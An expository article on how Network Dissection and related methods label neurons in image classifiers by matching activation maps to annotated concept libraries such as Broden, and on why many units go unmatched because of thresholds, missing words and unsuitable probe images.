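# Limits of pixel-level annotated concept libraries for finding what neurons represent

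## How units are labelled by comparison with annotated pixels

A neural network that classifies photographs passes each one through a series of layers, each made up of many small computations of the same kind, called neurons. Engineers choose how many neurons there are and how they connect, but training determines what each neuron responds to, without describing it in words. One way to get a description is to show the network photographs in which people have marked the pixels that show a dog, a brick wall or the sky. Researchers note where each neuron responds strongly and name it after the marked concept that best matches those areas. The names and the marked photographs make up a concept library. A neuron can only receive a name that is in the library, and many neurons match no concept there well enough to receive one. Often, the library's limitations are at least as likely to be the reason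 as anything about the neuron.

### Units, activation maps and why anyone wants names

*Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) defines a unit as a smaller part of a network that can have a meaning of its own. The simplest examples are a single neuron and, in a convolutional network, a single channel. A convolutional network applies the same small filter at every position of an image, so each channel produces a grid of numbers, one for each position, called the unit's activation map. *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* (Bau, Zhu and colleagues, 2020) studied VGG-16, a classifier whose last convolutional layer has 512 units. For a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, each of these units produces a 14 by 14 map. A high value near the top left of the map means that whatever the unit responds to is probably near the top left of the photograph.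 The map gives only a rough location, because neighbouring values correspond to positions sixteen pixels apart in the photograph.

Before there was an automatic method, people named units by eye, looking at the image patches that activated a unit most strongly and writing down a phrase. Zhou, Bau and colleagues (2017), in *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection*, objected that this does not scale to large networks. For Oikarinen and colleagues, a good explanation of a unit approximates the function from input to activation in terms a person can follow. It should let a reader predict which pictures will activate the unit strongly and which will not. Zaigrajew, Piechota and colleagues (2026), in *LINE*, want such labels for auditing networks before anyone relies on them in healthcare or the justice system. *Curve Detectors*, an article in the online journal Distill,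 describes the most ambitious hope, which is that researchers could in principle reverse engineer the whole network if every neuron were meaningful and the connections between neurons formed meaningful circuits. The same passage acknowledges that not every neuron is meaningful.

Many researchers studying language models had given up on single neurons and turned to sparse autoencoders, which are second networks that rewrite a layer's activity as many features with only a few active at once. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that neurons in the model's feed-forward layers are as sparse a basis as those features. Single units are therefore worth studying again, and how to name them still matters.

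### Network Dissection, step by step

*Network Dissection* (Bau, Zhou and colleagues, 2017) automated the comparison of units with annotated pixels. Its concept library, the Broadly and Densely Labeled Dataset (Broden), merges five existing collections: ADE, OpenSurfaces, Pascal-Context, Pascal-Part and the Describable Textures Dataset. Broden holds 1,197 concepts in six categories (scenes, objects, parts, materials, textures and colours). In each image, the pixels labelled with a concept form that concept's mask. Masks can overlap, so a black pixel on a cat's front leg belongs to the masks for "cat", "leg" and "black". For scenes and textures, the mask is the whole image.

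The method treats each unit as a program for outlining things in pictures and scores it on 1,197 outlining tasks it was never trained for.

The first step is to run the probe images through the network and store every unit's activation maps. Network Dissection uses the Broden images as its probe images. The procedure needs no further training and does not change the network.

Next comes a threshold that separates "firing" from "not firing". For each unit $k$, the method pools the values from all positions in all images and finds the level $T_k$ that only 0.5% of them exceed:

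$$P(a_k > T_k) = 0.005$$

Because each unit has its own threshold, a unit whose values are all small fires at the same share of positions as one whose values are large. On a 14 by 14 map, 0.5% is just under one position per image on average. The firing can be very uneven across images. A unit might fire at fifty positions in a photograph of an airliner and at none in the next fifty photographs.

The 0.5% threshold is a choice that affects which labels units receive. Zhou and colleagues varied it from 0.25% to 4%. Below 0.5%, the method found fewer objects. Above 0.5%, units more often received general labels such as colours and textures. With a loose enough threshold, the best label for both a unit selective for paintings and a unit selective for horses was "brown".

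The activation map is much smaller than the photograph, so the third step enlarges it to the size of the concept masks. Bilinear interpolation fills the gaps between known values with weighted averages of the neighbouring values. It places each known value at the centre of the unit's receptive field, the region of the photograph that feeds into that value. The pixels whose enlarged values reach $T_k$ form the unit's own mask.

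There are now two masks for each image, one from the unit and one from the people who labelled the concept. The method compares them by intersection over union (IoU), which is the number of pixels that the two masks share divided by the number that lie in either:

$$\mathrm{IoU}_{k,c} = \frac{\sum_x |M_k(x) \cap L_c(x)|}{\sum_x |M_k(x) \cup L_c(x)|}$$

Here $M_k(x)$ is the mask of unit $k$ in image $x$, $L_c(x)$ is the mask of concept $c$ in the same image, and the bars denote a pixel count. The score is 1 if the masks coincide and 0 if they never overlap. The method adds up the pixels over the dataset before it divides, so each pair of unit and concept gets one score for the whole dataset. It leaves out images that have no label from the concept's category, so a photograph with no material labels does not lower a unit's score for "wood".

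Finally, the method labels each unit with its highest-scoring concept if the score exceeds a cut-off of 0.04, and drops any other concepts that also pass. The unit and its label are called a match. A unit with no concept above the cut-off is unmatched.

Bau and colleagues report that changing the cut-off changes how many units count as detectors but leaves the ranking of networks stable. This supports using the method to compare networks, but it doesn't settle whether an individual unit that scores 0.038, just below the cut-off, should count as a detector.

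### A worked example

The grid below represents an 8-by-8-pixel picture with a dog in it. D marks pixels that are only in the annotators' "dog" mask, U marks pixels that are only in the unit's mask, and B marks pixels that are in both.

```
.  .  .  .  .  .  .  .
.  .  U  U  U  .  .  .
.  .  B  B  B  D  D  .
.  .  B  B  B  D  D  .
.  .  D  D  D  D  D  .
.  .  D  D  D  D  D  .
.  .  .  .  .  .  .  .
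.  .  .  .  .  .  .  .
```

The masks share 6 pixels. Together they cover 6 + 3 + 14 = 23 pixels, so the IoU on this picture alone is 6/23, or about 0.26.

Two more pictures add to the union but not to the intersection. One shows a car with labelled wheels and no dog, but the unit fires on 4 of the picture's pixels, which adds 4 to the union. The other shows a large dog of 30 pixels, seen from behind, on which the unit does not fire, which adds 30. The score for "dog" over all three pictures is 6/57, about 0.11.

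The same unit also has a score for "head". Suppose the head in the first picture covers 8 pixels, including all 6 of those marked B. The union there is 9 + 8 − 6 = 11. The car again adds 4, and the last picture adds 10 pixels that the annotators marked as head and the unit missed. The score is 6/25, or 0.24, so the unit is labelled only "head", although "dog" also cleared 0.04.

Real IoU scores can be far below 1 even for a unit that detects its concept well. On the *Network Dissection* project page, Bau, Zhou and colleagues show thirty units from three networks, with scores from 0.058 to 0.293. The 2020 paper's main example, unit 150 in the last convolutional layer of VGG-16, scored 0.09 for "airplane". The network's training labels named scenes and never airplanes. Yet a simple threshold on the unit's peak activation distinguished airliners and warplanes from the other objects in ImageNet,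 a separate photograph collection, with 85.6% balanced accuracy. IoU measures how well a unit traces an object's outline, so a unit can evidently score low while still being quite good at detecting that the object is present.

The 2020 version raised the threshold from 0.5% to 1% and used concept masks from a segmentation model (a network trained to label what each pixel shows) instead of human annotators. It also expanded the list of concepts to 1,825. The logic and the 4% cut-off stayed the same.

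### Three readings of "no match"

A toy example from Oikarinen and colleagues shows how much a unit's label depends on the list of available names. Six pictures show a dog, a cat, another dog, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo, and a unit fires on the first three. The example counts whole pictures instead of pixels, which simplifies the arithmetic. "Pet" scores an IoU of 1, "dog" 0.67, "animal" 0.5 and "cat" 0.33. IoU works well here because names that are too narrow or too broad both score lower, and it was one of only five measures out of eighteen that passed the paper's two sanity checks.

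But if the library did not include "pet", the unit would be labelled a dog detector with a score of 0.67, and nothing in the score would show that the label was wrong. The same unit would score 0 on every concept and go unmatched if the library held only "bear", "monkey" and "flamingo".

Bau and colleagues wrote in 2017 that their method works only as well as its dataset, and that a unit which matches a concept people understand will still score badly if Broden lacks that concept. Zhou and colleagues gave "the corner of a room" as an example of something a unit might detect that is hard to name and absent from the library.

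Part of the problem is how the word "interpretable" is used. Both papers define interpretability as alignment with a set of human concepts, then measure it with the particular set in Broden. A unit that matches none of these concepts is then naturally called "uninterpretable", as if that were a fact about the unit alone. *Learning Encoding-Decoding Direction Pairs to Unveil Concepts of Influence* (2025) still counts a detector as interpretable if its IoU exceeds 0.04, and reports 407 such detectors among the 512 directions it learned in one network. The other 105 failed a test against a fixed list of concepts, which doesn't establish whether a person could make sense of them.

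A missing match may be taken to mean any of three things. The weakest claim, which the procedure directly supports, is that no concept in this library fits the unit, given these images, this threshold and this cut-off. A much stronger claim is that no human concept fits, so that even a patient observer free to use any words could not say what the unit responds to. The third is that the unit does nothing useful, and the network would classify just as well without it. The last two claims are independent, because a unit might respond to something everyone can name and still contribute nothing, or be essential to the network while responding to something nobody has a word for.

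A unit that matches nothing in the library can be called unnameable only if the library holds more or less everything a person could recognise in the images. A recent case suggests that even people, who have no fixed list, can overlook a concept. Interpretability researchers had long used one neuron in an image network as a standard example of a unit that mixes unrelated things, because it fired for animal faces and for the fronts of cars. In October 2026 Nick Cammarata, a researcher at the company Goodfire, looked at the pictures again and concluded that the neuron detected V shapes. In an essay quoted at length in *I Can See Everything* on the blog thezvi, Cammarata calls such mixing "often more a claim about the observer than the neuron". According to Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*, the neuron also fires for pool tables but not for a dobermann's face. The same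 article reports an objection from Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, who worries that understanding some of what a neuron does will not guarantee a complete picture. That is a fair warning about the names people do find, but it does not support the idea that a unit without a name represents nothing nameable.

Concluding that a unit without a match has no use requires a different assumption, that a network does its useful work only through concepts people have words for. An experiment in the original paper is evidence against this. Bau and colleagues took the 256 units in the last convolutional layer of AlexNet, an early image classifier, and applied a random rotation, which replaces each unit with a mixture of all 256. The number of distinct concepts that matched some unit fell by 80%, but no information was lost, because the later layers could undo the rotation exactly. Zhou and colleagues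 then retrained the top layers of a similar network, and accuracy was 51.7% on rotated activity and 51.9% on unrotated activity. A layer can therefore lose most of its matches and remain about as useful for classification. However, the rotated units are artificial, and the unmatched units in an ordinary network might still do nothing useful. Testing this requires setting their output to zero and seeing what the network can no longer do.

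## How many units go unmatched, and how many of those people can name

Unmatched units often make up most of a layer. MIT CSAIL, the laboratory where Bau and Zhou worked, put Network Dissection's results for individual layers online, on pages titled with their counts. *99/256 units covering 61 concepts with IoU ≥ 0.04* covers the last of AlexNet's five convolutional layers after long training on photographs of places. The other 157 units, 61% of the layer, got no label. The result was almost the same after about half as much training (*102/256 units covering 64 concepts*). The library does worse lower in the network, leaving 74% of units in the third layer unmatched (*101/384 units covering 38 concepts*).

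The share of units without a match also depends heavily on the task a network learns. Some AlexNets learned without human labels, for instance by predicting the sound that goes with a video frame or the motion of the camera. In their last convolutional layers, the results were *48/256 units covering 21 concepts* for sound and *37/256 units covering 13 concepts* for camera motion, so 81% and 86% of the units had no match. Zhou and colleagues found that networks trained this way develop many texture detectors and relatively few object detectors. Broden has labels for 584 objects and only 47 textures, which may be part of why so few of these networks' units match anything.

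### Matched units and matched concepts

The papers usually report how many distinct concepts match at least one unit, not how many units match a concept. Zhou and colleagues preferred the count of concepts because it measures how diverse a layer's detectors are. The unmatched share is hard to infer from that count, because many units can have the same label. In slides for a 2017 conference talk, Bau and colleagues reported that 81 of the 256 units in AlexNet's last convolutional layer detected objects, but that these units detected only 40 different objects.

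The two counts can differ much more. Early in an AlexNet's training, 166 of the 384 units in its fourth layer matched a concept, but together they covered only 20 concepts. That 43% share of matched units is higher than in the last layer of the fully trained network, but at least nineteen of the units are labelled "grass". In an early snapshot of the last layer, 88 of 256 units matched, covering 29 concepts. With more training, the number of matched units rose only to 102, while the number of concepts more than doubled, to 64.

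Bau and colleagues found matches for 93 concepts among the 512 units in VGG-16's last convolutional layer: 51 object classes, 22 parts, 12 materials and 8 colours. Two layers earlier, the total was 70. Each unit gets only one label, so at least 93 units, or 18% of the last layer, matched a concept. The true number is higher because several units share labels such as "airplane" and "head", but the concept count does not show how much higher.

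The same paper also examined a generative network, which produces pictures of kitchens instead of classifying photographs. The layer with the most matches has 512 units. Bau and colleagues list 19 object-specific units, 41 that match parts of objects, one that matches a material and six that match colours. Taken literally, this means 67 units are matched and 87% of the layer is unmatched. But they also say that "oven" and "chair" each match many units, so the figures may count concepts instead of units. In that case, at least 67 units are matched.

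ResNet, a much deeper classifier, matched more distinct concepts than any other network in the 2017 comparison, but VGG came first when Zhou and colleagues divided the number of concepts by the number of units. Neither figure is the share of ResNet's units that match a concept, which can depend on details of the design. In *On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations* (2022), Godfrey, Brown and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 without the step that sets negative values to zero at the end of each block of layers. It had far fewer matched units than a standard ResNet-50, and so did ConvNeXt, a newer design that also lacks this step.

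### What people could name in AlexNet

Bau, Zhou and their colleagues used paid raters on Amazon Mechanical Turk to compare the library's labels with people's own descriptions for units in an AlexNet trained on places.

The descriptions came from an earlier study, in which three raters independently looked at the image patches that activated a unit most strongly. Each wrote a short phrase and gave a confidence score. The researchers kept the most common phrase when the raters agreed and the one with the highest confidence score when they did not. They counted a unit as interpretable only if raters then judged the chosen phrase valid.

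For each of these units, raters saw fifteen images with the most strongly activating regions highlighted, together with a word or phrase. They answered yes or no to whether it described most of the highlighted regions. Raters saw a random mix of human phrases and Network Dissection labels, without being told which was which. A second group of raters judged the human phrases, so nobody judged their own wording.

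| Layer | Units people could name | Human phrases accepted | Library labels accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| conv1 | 57 of 96 (59%) | 82% | 37% |
| conv2 | 126 of 256 (49%) | 76% | 56% |
| conv3 | 247 of 384 (64%) | 83% | 54% |
| conv4 | 258 of 384 (67%) | 82% | 59% |
| conv5 | 194 of 256 (76%) | 91% | 71% |

People could name 882 of the 1,376 units, or 64%. The library's labels did worse than human phrases in every layer, by 45 percentage points in the first layer and by 20 to 29 points in the others.

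Bau and colleagues attribute the poor result in the first layer to the library, because Broden's colours and textures could describe only a minority of the units there. Almost all of the layer's nameable units are colour units (36) or texture units (19). Raters accepted 44% of the library's labels for the colour units and 26% for the texture units, compared with 92% and 68% of the human phrases. Broden has eleven colour names. Its textures include "lined" and "banded", but a unit in an early layer may respond to an edge at one angle, and neither word specifies an angle.

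In the last layer, conv5, raters accepted the library's label for only 39% of the 23 texture units but the human phrase for 96%, an even larger gap than for textures in the first layer. This gap has little effect on the layer's overall figure because 114 of its 194 nameable units are object units, for which raters accepted 75% of library labels and 90% of human phrases. So the overall gap is widest at the bottom of the network largely because colours and textures dominate there.

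The comparison somewhat favours the human phrases, because the study kept only units whose human phrase had already passed one round of judging and did not screen the library's labels in the same way. A label that differs from the human phrase may also still be right. For one unit in conv4, people wrote "windows" and the library's best label was "chequered". For another, people wrote "horizontal lines" and the library's best label was "crosswalk". Each pair could describe much the same pictures.

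Subtracting the number of matched units from the number people could name in the human study gives a minimum for how many unmatched units people can name. In conv5, people could name 194 units and about 99 had a match, so at least 95 of the 157 unmatched units were nameable. The same subtraction for conv3 gives at least 146 of 283. The true numbers are higher if people could not name some of the matched units. These figures are approximate because the two sets of counts may come from different training runs, though Bau and colleagues found that retraining AlexNet from different random starting points gave similar numbers of matched units.

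The cut-off probably leaves some of these units unmatched even though the library contains a suitable word. Raters accepted the library's labels for 71% of the 194 nameable units in conv5, or about 138 units, but only about 99 units pass the 0.04 cut-off. The study therefore seems to have included labels that score below it, and raters seem to have accepted some of them. Zhou and colleagues describe the percentages as average votes, so 138 may not be an exact count.

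### Is the cut-off too low?

The philosopher Timo Freiesleben thinks the cut-off is too lenient. Freiesleben (2023), in *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts*, argues that a unit represents a concept only if it fires when the concept is present and the network's handling of the concept changes when the unit is removed. He doubts that single units generally meet this standard, and the second half of it requires ablation. His objections to the matching itself are mostly about numbers:

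- The cut-off of 0.04 is surprisingly low, and nobody explains it.
- Even the best examples reach an IoU of only about 0.3.
- Only a small fraction of ResNet's units exceed 0.04 for any concept.
- Only about a quarter of the library's concepts match any unit.
- Many units share a concept, with up to 37 units in ResNet matching "airplane".

He is right about the cut-off. The only defence of it in the 2017 papers is the stable ranking of networks. His figure for the best examples is also about right. The top score on the Bau and colleagues project page is 0.293, for a unit in ResNet that detects trains, and their conference slides show a unit in another network, DenseNet, at 0.327.

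These scores are low, but they should be compared with chance. Freiesleben describes a match at the cut-off as highlighting the same regions "in 4% of cases", but IoU isn't a rate of success across cases. Suppose a unit's mask covered 0.5% of the pixels at random. It would contain about 0.5% of any concept's pixels, and the union would be at least as large as the concept, so the IoU would be below 0.005. The cut-off of 0.04 is eight times that. In practice the margin over chance is smaller, because each unit gets the best of 1,197 scores and some concepts appear in as few as ten images, where a high overlap by chance is more likely. Even so, 0.04 is well above what a random mask would typically score.

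The claim about the library's concepts is harder to interpret. AlexNet's last layer matches only 61 of Broden's 1,197 concepts, or 5%, so a quarter would be a good result by comparison. A layer of 256 units with one label each can match at most 21% of the library. A low percentage may mean that most of the concepts aren't useful to the network, or that it has too few units to give each concept its own detector.

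Freiesleben's statement that only a small fraction of ResNet's units match a concept is the only one that the papers' text does not confirm. Zhou and colleagues report the number of distinct concepts divided by the number of units, which understates the share of matched units when several units have the same label. By Freiesleben's own figures, units in the last convolutional layer of ResNet-152 match a quarter of Broden, or about 300 concepts, and the layer has 2,048 units. At least 15% of the units must therefore match a concept, and the share could be far higher if many concepts have several units each, as "airplane" does.

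His criticism is strongest as a warning about what a match means. A unit that scores just above the 0.04 cut-off for "tree" may respond to much else besides trees. Raising the cut-off would remove weak matches but leave many more units without a label. Only six of the first nineteen units listed on MIT CSAIL's page for AlexNet's last layer score 0.10 or higher.

### How the analyst's threshold sets the unmatched share

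The more recent *From Colors to Classes* (Dorszewski, Tětková and colleagues, 2025) shows how directly the choice of cut-off can determine the result. The study labelled the units of four vision transformers, which are image networks that can relate distant parts of a picture to each other from the first layer. It used CLIP-Dissect, which needs no concept masks. This method takes the images that activate a unit most strongly and chooses the word that fits them best, according to a model trained on pictures and captions. The analyst still has to decide how high the resulting similarity score, which is not an IoU, must be before the label counts.

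Oikarinen and Weng, who created CLIP-Dissect, suggested a cut-off of 0.16. Dorszewski and colleagues pointed out that the scores depend on the list of words and the probe images, so a fixed cut-off does not carry over to other settings. They used each layer's mean score as its cut-off. These cut-offs averaged 0.17 across layers for three of the transformers and 0.21 for the fourth, DINOv2. A unit that scores 0.19 would therefore keep its label in a typical layer of the first three but lose it in a typical layer of DINOv2.

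Each transformer layer that Dorszewski and colleagues examined has 768 units. On average, between 309 and 331 of them passed, depending on the model, leaving 57% to 60% unmatched. In the last layer they examined in a ResNet-50, 56% were unmatched. They wanted similar numbers of labelled units so that they could compare the labels across models, and the rule works well for that. But the unmatched share it produces is hardly a finding about the networks, because some scores in a layer must fall below their mean unless they are all equal, however good the labels are.

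About the same number of units passed in early and late layers, but early layers had fewer than 100 distinct concepts and late layers had around twice as many. In the first layer of one transformer, 19 units had the label "green".

People's judgements give a lower estimate of how many units have no clear meaning. In a user study by Oikarinen and Weng, cited by Dorszewski and colleagues, about 20 to 30% of units had no simple description. That is roughly a third to a half of the share that fell below the mean in the transformers, though the comparison is loose because the networks differed. The Mechanical Turk study of AlexNet's last convolutional layer gave a similar figure, with people failing to name 24% of the units, while Network Dissection left about 61% without a match.

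## What the library leaves out, in words and in images

In AlexNet's last convolutional layer, people could name at least 95 of the 157 units that Network Dissection left unmatched. The cut-off explains some of these cases. In others, Broden lacked a suitable word, or had the word but lacked suitable pictures. Both gaps result from how Bau, Zhou and their colleagues assembled the library, though most of their decisions were sensible.

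### How Broden got its words

The five collections behind Broden often had different names for the same thing, so Bau and colleagues had to reconcile the names. They required every class to correspond to an English word. Fixed compounds such as "pool table" count as words, but descriptions made up on the spot, such as "the corner of a room", do not.

Labels that shared a synonym became one class. This stops the same object from appearing under two names, but it groups images by word rather than by appearance. For example, cats' legs and chairs' legs probably share the class "leg", though they look little alike.

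Bau and colleagues also ignored distinctions of position, such as "left" and "top". Pascal-Part labels some pixels as a cat's left front leg, but Broden's part label for those pixels is just "leg". A unit that fires only for legs on one side of an animal could at best score as a poor detector of "leg".

The merging could also go too far. "Machine" can be a synonym for "car", and treating it as one might have put cars in the same class as other machines, so Bau and colleagues barred 29 synonyms as too general. They seem to have barred these words only as synonyms, because "machine" is still a class of its own. *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations* (Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues, 2022) lists it among the Broden concepts that one method used to explain the prediction "physics lab". The rule therefore mostly protects narrow classes. Broden has no rule that builds wide classes out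 of narrow ones, so a pixel on the cat's leg does not get the label "animal".

Finally, Bau and colleagues dropped every label with fewer than ten images, so the library has no class for those concepts, even if a unit detects them reliably.

The remaining classes fall into six categories:

| Category | Classes | Average images per class | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scenes | 468 | 38 | ADE |
| Objects | 584 | 491 | ADE, Pascal-Context |
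| Parts | 234 | 854 | ADE, Pascal-Part |
| Materials | 32 | 1,703 | OpenSurfaces |
| Textures | 47 | 140 | Describable Textures Dataset |
| Colours | 11 | 59,250 | Generated by a program |

The rows add up to 1,376, which is 179 more than the library's 1,197 classes, most likely because some words belong to two categories and the total counts them only once. For example, a door is both an object in a room and a part of a car. Ramaswamy and colleagues mention a method that has 660 concepts available from Broden's objects and parts, while those two rows add up to 818. If the 660 covers both rows in full, words that are both objects and parts account for 158 of the 179 extra entries.

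### Many objects, few textures and no shapes

Broden has twelve object classes for every texture class, and the gap in the number of labelled images is wider. Multiplying the number of classes by the average number of images per class gives about 287,000 appearances of a labelled object and about 6,600 of a labelled texture. All the texture labels come from one collection, separate from ADE, so a chequered floor in an ADE kitchen image can have the label "floor" but not "chequered".

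The shortage of texture words probably matters more than any shortage of object words. *Learning Encoding-Decoding Direction Pairs to Unveil Concepts of Influence* reports matches by category for a layer of 2,048 units in Inception-v3, a classifier trained on the ImageNet photographs. The 833 units that had a match covered 42 objects and 34 textures. If the texture list was Broden's, the units matched 72% of the available textures but only 7% of the objects. A list whose names are mostly matched is more likely to be missing something than a list with hundreds of unmatched names. This argument is rough because the texture scores come from a separate and much smaller set of pictures.

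None of the 2,048 units matched a colour. Eleven colour names may be too few, but colour units are also rare in late layers like this one.

Other patterns have no entry because of the form a concept has to take in Broden, which is a word attached to a set of pixels:

- **Orientation.** "Lined" fits lines at any angle.
- **Curves.** Broden has no category for shapes, so nothing in it corresponds to an arc that bends one way, which is what the curve detectors described in Distill respond to.
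- **Spacing.** "Chequered" covers a chessboard and a finely checked shirt alike.
- **Written text.** ADE's annotators marked signboards and trade names. A unit that responds to lettering anywhere, including on book covers and T-shirts, would overlap those masks only in part.
- **Relations.** Annotators can mark the rider and the horse, but no pixels show that one is on top of the other.
- **Actions.** Broden's six categories have no place for running or pouring.

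Some properties have no location. In *Interpreting Face Inference Models using Hierarchical Network Dissection*, Teotia, Lapedriza and Ostadabbas (2021) labelled units in networks that analyse faces and found some that were sensitive to a person's apparent age, which no single part of the face shows. Other facial concepts, such as "nose" and "pointy nose", occupy the same pixels, so comparing masks can hardly distinguish them. Teotia and colleagues built a "Face Dictionary" of facial concepts with sample images, and paired units with concepts using a probabilistic formula that allows for both difficulties.

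### A concept also needs pictures

A word in the library is no help if the probe images do not show the thing it names. If no pixels are marked for that word, the intersection is always empty and the IoU is zero.

A unit will fire even if the probe images don't show what it represents, because its threshold guarantees firing at 0.5% of positions. Suppose a unit responds to birds' beaks and all the probe images are of kitchens. It will fire on whatever in a kitchen most resembles a beak, perhaps the spout of a kettle. If those areas overlap a labelled concept well enough, the unit gets a misleading name. Otherwise it goes unmatched.

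Ramaswamy and colleagues measured how much the choice of images matters by labelling the same network twice. They probed a ResNet18 trained to recognise 365 kinds of places, once with the 19,733 images of ADE20K and once with the 10,103 images of Pascal. Both sets are part of Broden.

In the layer just before the output, 123 units passed the 0.04 cut-off with both sets of images. The main text of the paper gives 60 of these as having very different labels in the two runs, and the appendix gives 69, so roughly half of the labels depended on the pictures. Some examples:

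| Unit | Label from ADE20K | Label from Pascal | IoU with ADE20K | IoU with Pascal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | plant | potted plant | 0.082 | 0.194 |
| 239 | pool table | horse | 0.069 | 0.171 |
| 257 | tent | bus | 0.042 | 0.279 |
| 384 | washer | bicycle | 0.043 | 0.201 |
| 446 | pool table | TV monitor | 0.193 | 0.086 |

The most instructive case is unit 257, which looks like an excellent bus detector on Pascal's images, with a score close to the best that Bau and colleagues published for any unit. On ADE20K's images, its best match is "tent", with a score of 0.042, only just above the cut-off. ADE20K does have a label for buses, "autobus", which two other units in the same layer received, but for unit 257 it must have scored no higher than "tent". ADE20K therefore missed the match with buses because of its images, not because it lacked the label.

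Dogs appear in 12.0% of Pascal's images and 0.5% of ADE20K's. Pascal's bedroom photographs tend to show a person or an animal asleep on a bed that fills most of the picture, while ADE20K's show the whole room.

Ramaswamy and colleagues considered whether the units might respond to both things, and each set of images had exposed only one of the two responses. They rejected this explanation because only seven of the 69 units scored above 0.04 for both labels on the same images. That check is weaker than it looks, because "bus" scores exactly 0.0 on ADE20K for several units that were labelled "bus" using Pascal's images. This would happen if ADE20K had no label spelled "bus", in which case the zeros aren't evidence about the units. The count of 69 is also a little high, since it includes two units labelled "car" in one run and "bus" in the other.

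Methods that don't label single units have the same problem. Ramaswamy and colleagues also tested TCAV, which represents a concept as a direction in the activity of a whole layer. They computed directions for 32 concepts from each of the two sets of images. If the choice of images made no difference, the two directions for a concept would have a cosine similarity of 1. The average was below 0.1, so the directions were close to perpendicular, although each separated images with the concept from images without it fairly well.

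### How much of a network the probe images can reveal

A third experiment by Ramaswamy and colleagues measures the mismatch. They kept the place classifier's features, reset its final layer, and retrained that layer on the probe images to reproduce the original network's predictions. The new layer had access to everything the network computes, far more than a list of concepts provides, so its accuracy should be an upper limit for any explanation built from the same images. It reached 63.7% with Pascal and 75.7% with ADE20K. The same test on a bird classifier, probed with pictures of birds, gave 89.3%.

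The ordering fits the idea that Pascal resembles the network's training photographs least. But Pascal also has only about 28 images for each of the 365 kinds of places, compared with about 54 for ADE20K, so some of the shortfall may come from having too few examples to retrain the layer. The bird classifier is a different network with fewer classes. The 63.7% figure does not measure the share of the network that Pascal can explain.

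Scarce pictures also affect the paper's separate result on how easily a network can learn the concepts. Ramaswamy and colleagues trained linear detectors for Broden's concepts on the features of a ResNet18. They scored the detectors by normalised average precision, which measures how well a detector ranks the right images first and adjusts for how rare the concept is. The median concept scored 7.6%, while the median place category, which such concepts are supposed to explain, scored 37.5%. For the prediction "bathroom", the five most important concepts, including "toilet" and "shower", were all harder to detect than the bathroom itself.

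They conclude that explanations should use only concepts that are easy to learn. But the comparison is uneven, because the place categories had 1.6 million training photographs, or about 4,400 each, while a Broden concept may have only a few dozen. A low score may therefore reflect a lack of examples more than the difficulty of the concept. Either way, Broden's total of 1,197 concepts overstates how many are usable, because many have too few pictures to show whether a network has learned them.

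Adding words and pictures is an obvious remedy, though Ramaswamy and colleagues also found a limit to how many concepts people can handle. They asked 100 people to identify concepts in photographs and then predict the network's answer. Participants recognised 72% of the concepts present when they had 8 to check, but 57% when they had 32, which also took them more than twice as long. Only 6% preferred explanations with 64 concepts. These findings are a good reason to keep explanations short when they add up many concepts to account for one prediction, but not to keep a concept library small, because someone reading a unit's label sees only the chosen word and never has to check the other 1,196.

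### A bird classifier probed with rooms and streets

Ramaswamy and colleagues used ADE20K to label 123 units, and seven of them got the label "pool table". With Pascal's images, the same seven units got the labels "airplane", "ceiling", "horse", "food", "bird", "motorbike" and "TV monitor". It seems unlikely that seven units in one layer of a place classifier would all represent pool tables.

The label "pool table" turned up again in a network where it was even less relevant, a ResNet50 trained to tell bird species apart. La Rosa and Gilpin (2025) studied this network in *Open Vocabulary Compositional Explanations for Neuron Alignment*. The bird photographs had no pixel-level annotations of relevant concepts, so a researcher who depends on human annotation would have to use images from another dataset. La Rosa and Gilpin tried this with ADE20K, which consists largely of indoor and street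 scenes, and labelled all 2,048 units of the last convolutional layer.

They divided each unit's activity into five ranges and gave each range its own label, which could combine up to three concepts with AND, OR and AND NOT. In the highest range, the concepts that fitted best included "pool table", with an IoU of 0.328, and "car", with 0.22. La Rosa and Gilpin call these hallucinations, which occur when the bird network processes objects that its own dataset doesn't contain. The units could also be left over from earlier training. The paper mentions pre-training data, which could well have included cars and pool tables if it was a general photograph collection. The labels would then be accurate but irrelevant to how the network identifies birds.

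A high IoU does not show that the library suits the network. An IoU of 0.328 is eight times Network Dissection's cut-off and slightly above the highest score in Bau and colleagues' 2017 slides, although the two procedures differ too much for a strict comparison. The average for the highest range was 0.052 with ADE20K, which is also above the cut-off, so a typical unit in this network would have looked matched even when probed with the wrong pictures. The average was 0.077 with bird photographs and bird concepts, using masks from a segmentation model that can mark any concept given to it as text.

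La Rosa and Gilpin then recruited 100 people to rate the labels from 1 to 5, based on how many of the concepts in a label met a given standard. They also tested a third approach, which used the bird photographs but took its words from COCO, a general collection of labelled pictures. It mostly produced labels such as "bird" and "animal".

| Pictures and words | Alignment | Precision | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|
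| ADE20K pictures, ADE20K words | 3.17 | 3.08 | 1.51 |
| Bird pictures, COCO words | 3.83 | 3.22 | 2.59 |
| Bird pictures, bird words | 3.32 | 3.27 | 4.30 |

Alignment measures whether the concepts appear where the unit fires, and precision measures whether they are as specific as what the pictures show. The ADE20K labels did almost as well as the bird labels on both. Raters saw pictures from the set that had produced each label, so someone judging "pool table" was probably looking at a pool table. The problem showed up only in relevance, which measures whether a concept helps to tell the network's classes apart. The ADE20K labels scored 1.51 on relevance, and the bird labels scored 4.30.

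The top and bottom rows differ in both pictures and vocabulary, and the middle row roughly separates their effects. Switching to bird pictures while keeping general words raises relevance by about 1.1 points. Adding words for species, body parts and plumage raises it by another 1.7. So the right pictures help, but a specialist vocabulary seems to help more.

Nearly any concept from a living room would score badly for relevance to bird identification, so the low score is partly just another measure of the mismatch. The study's 60 questions for the bird network were also divided among three approaches and three kinds of rating, so each average in the table covers only about seven labels, and each approach's labels came from different units. The gap between 1.51 and 4.30 is large enough to be credible despite these problems, but the smaller differences may not be.

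### Libraries built for one subject

Ramaswamy and colleagues recommend probe images that resemble the network's training data, but admit that few labelled collections exist. Some researchers have built their own.

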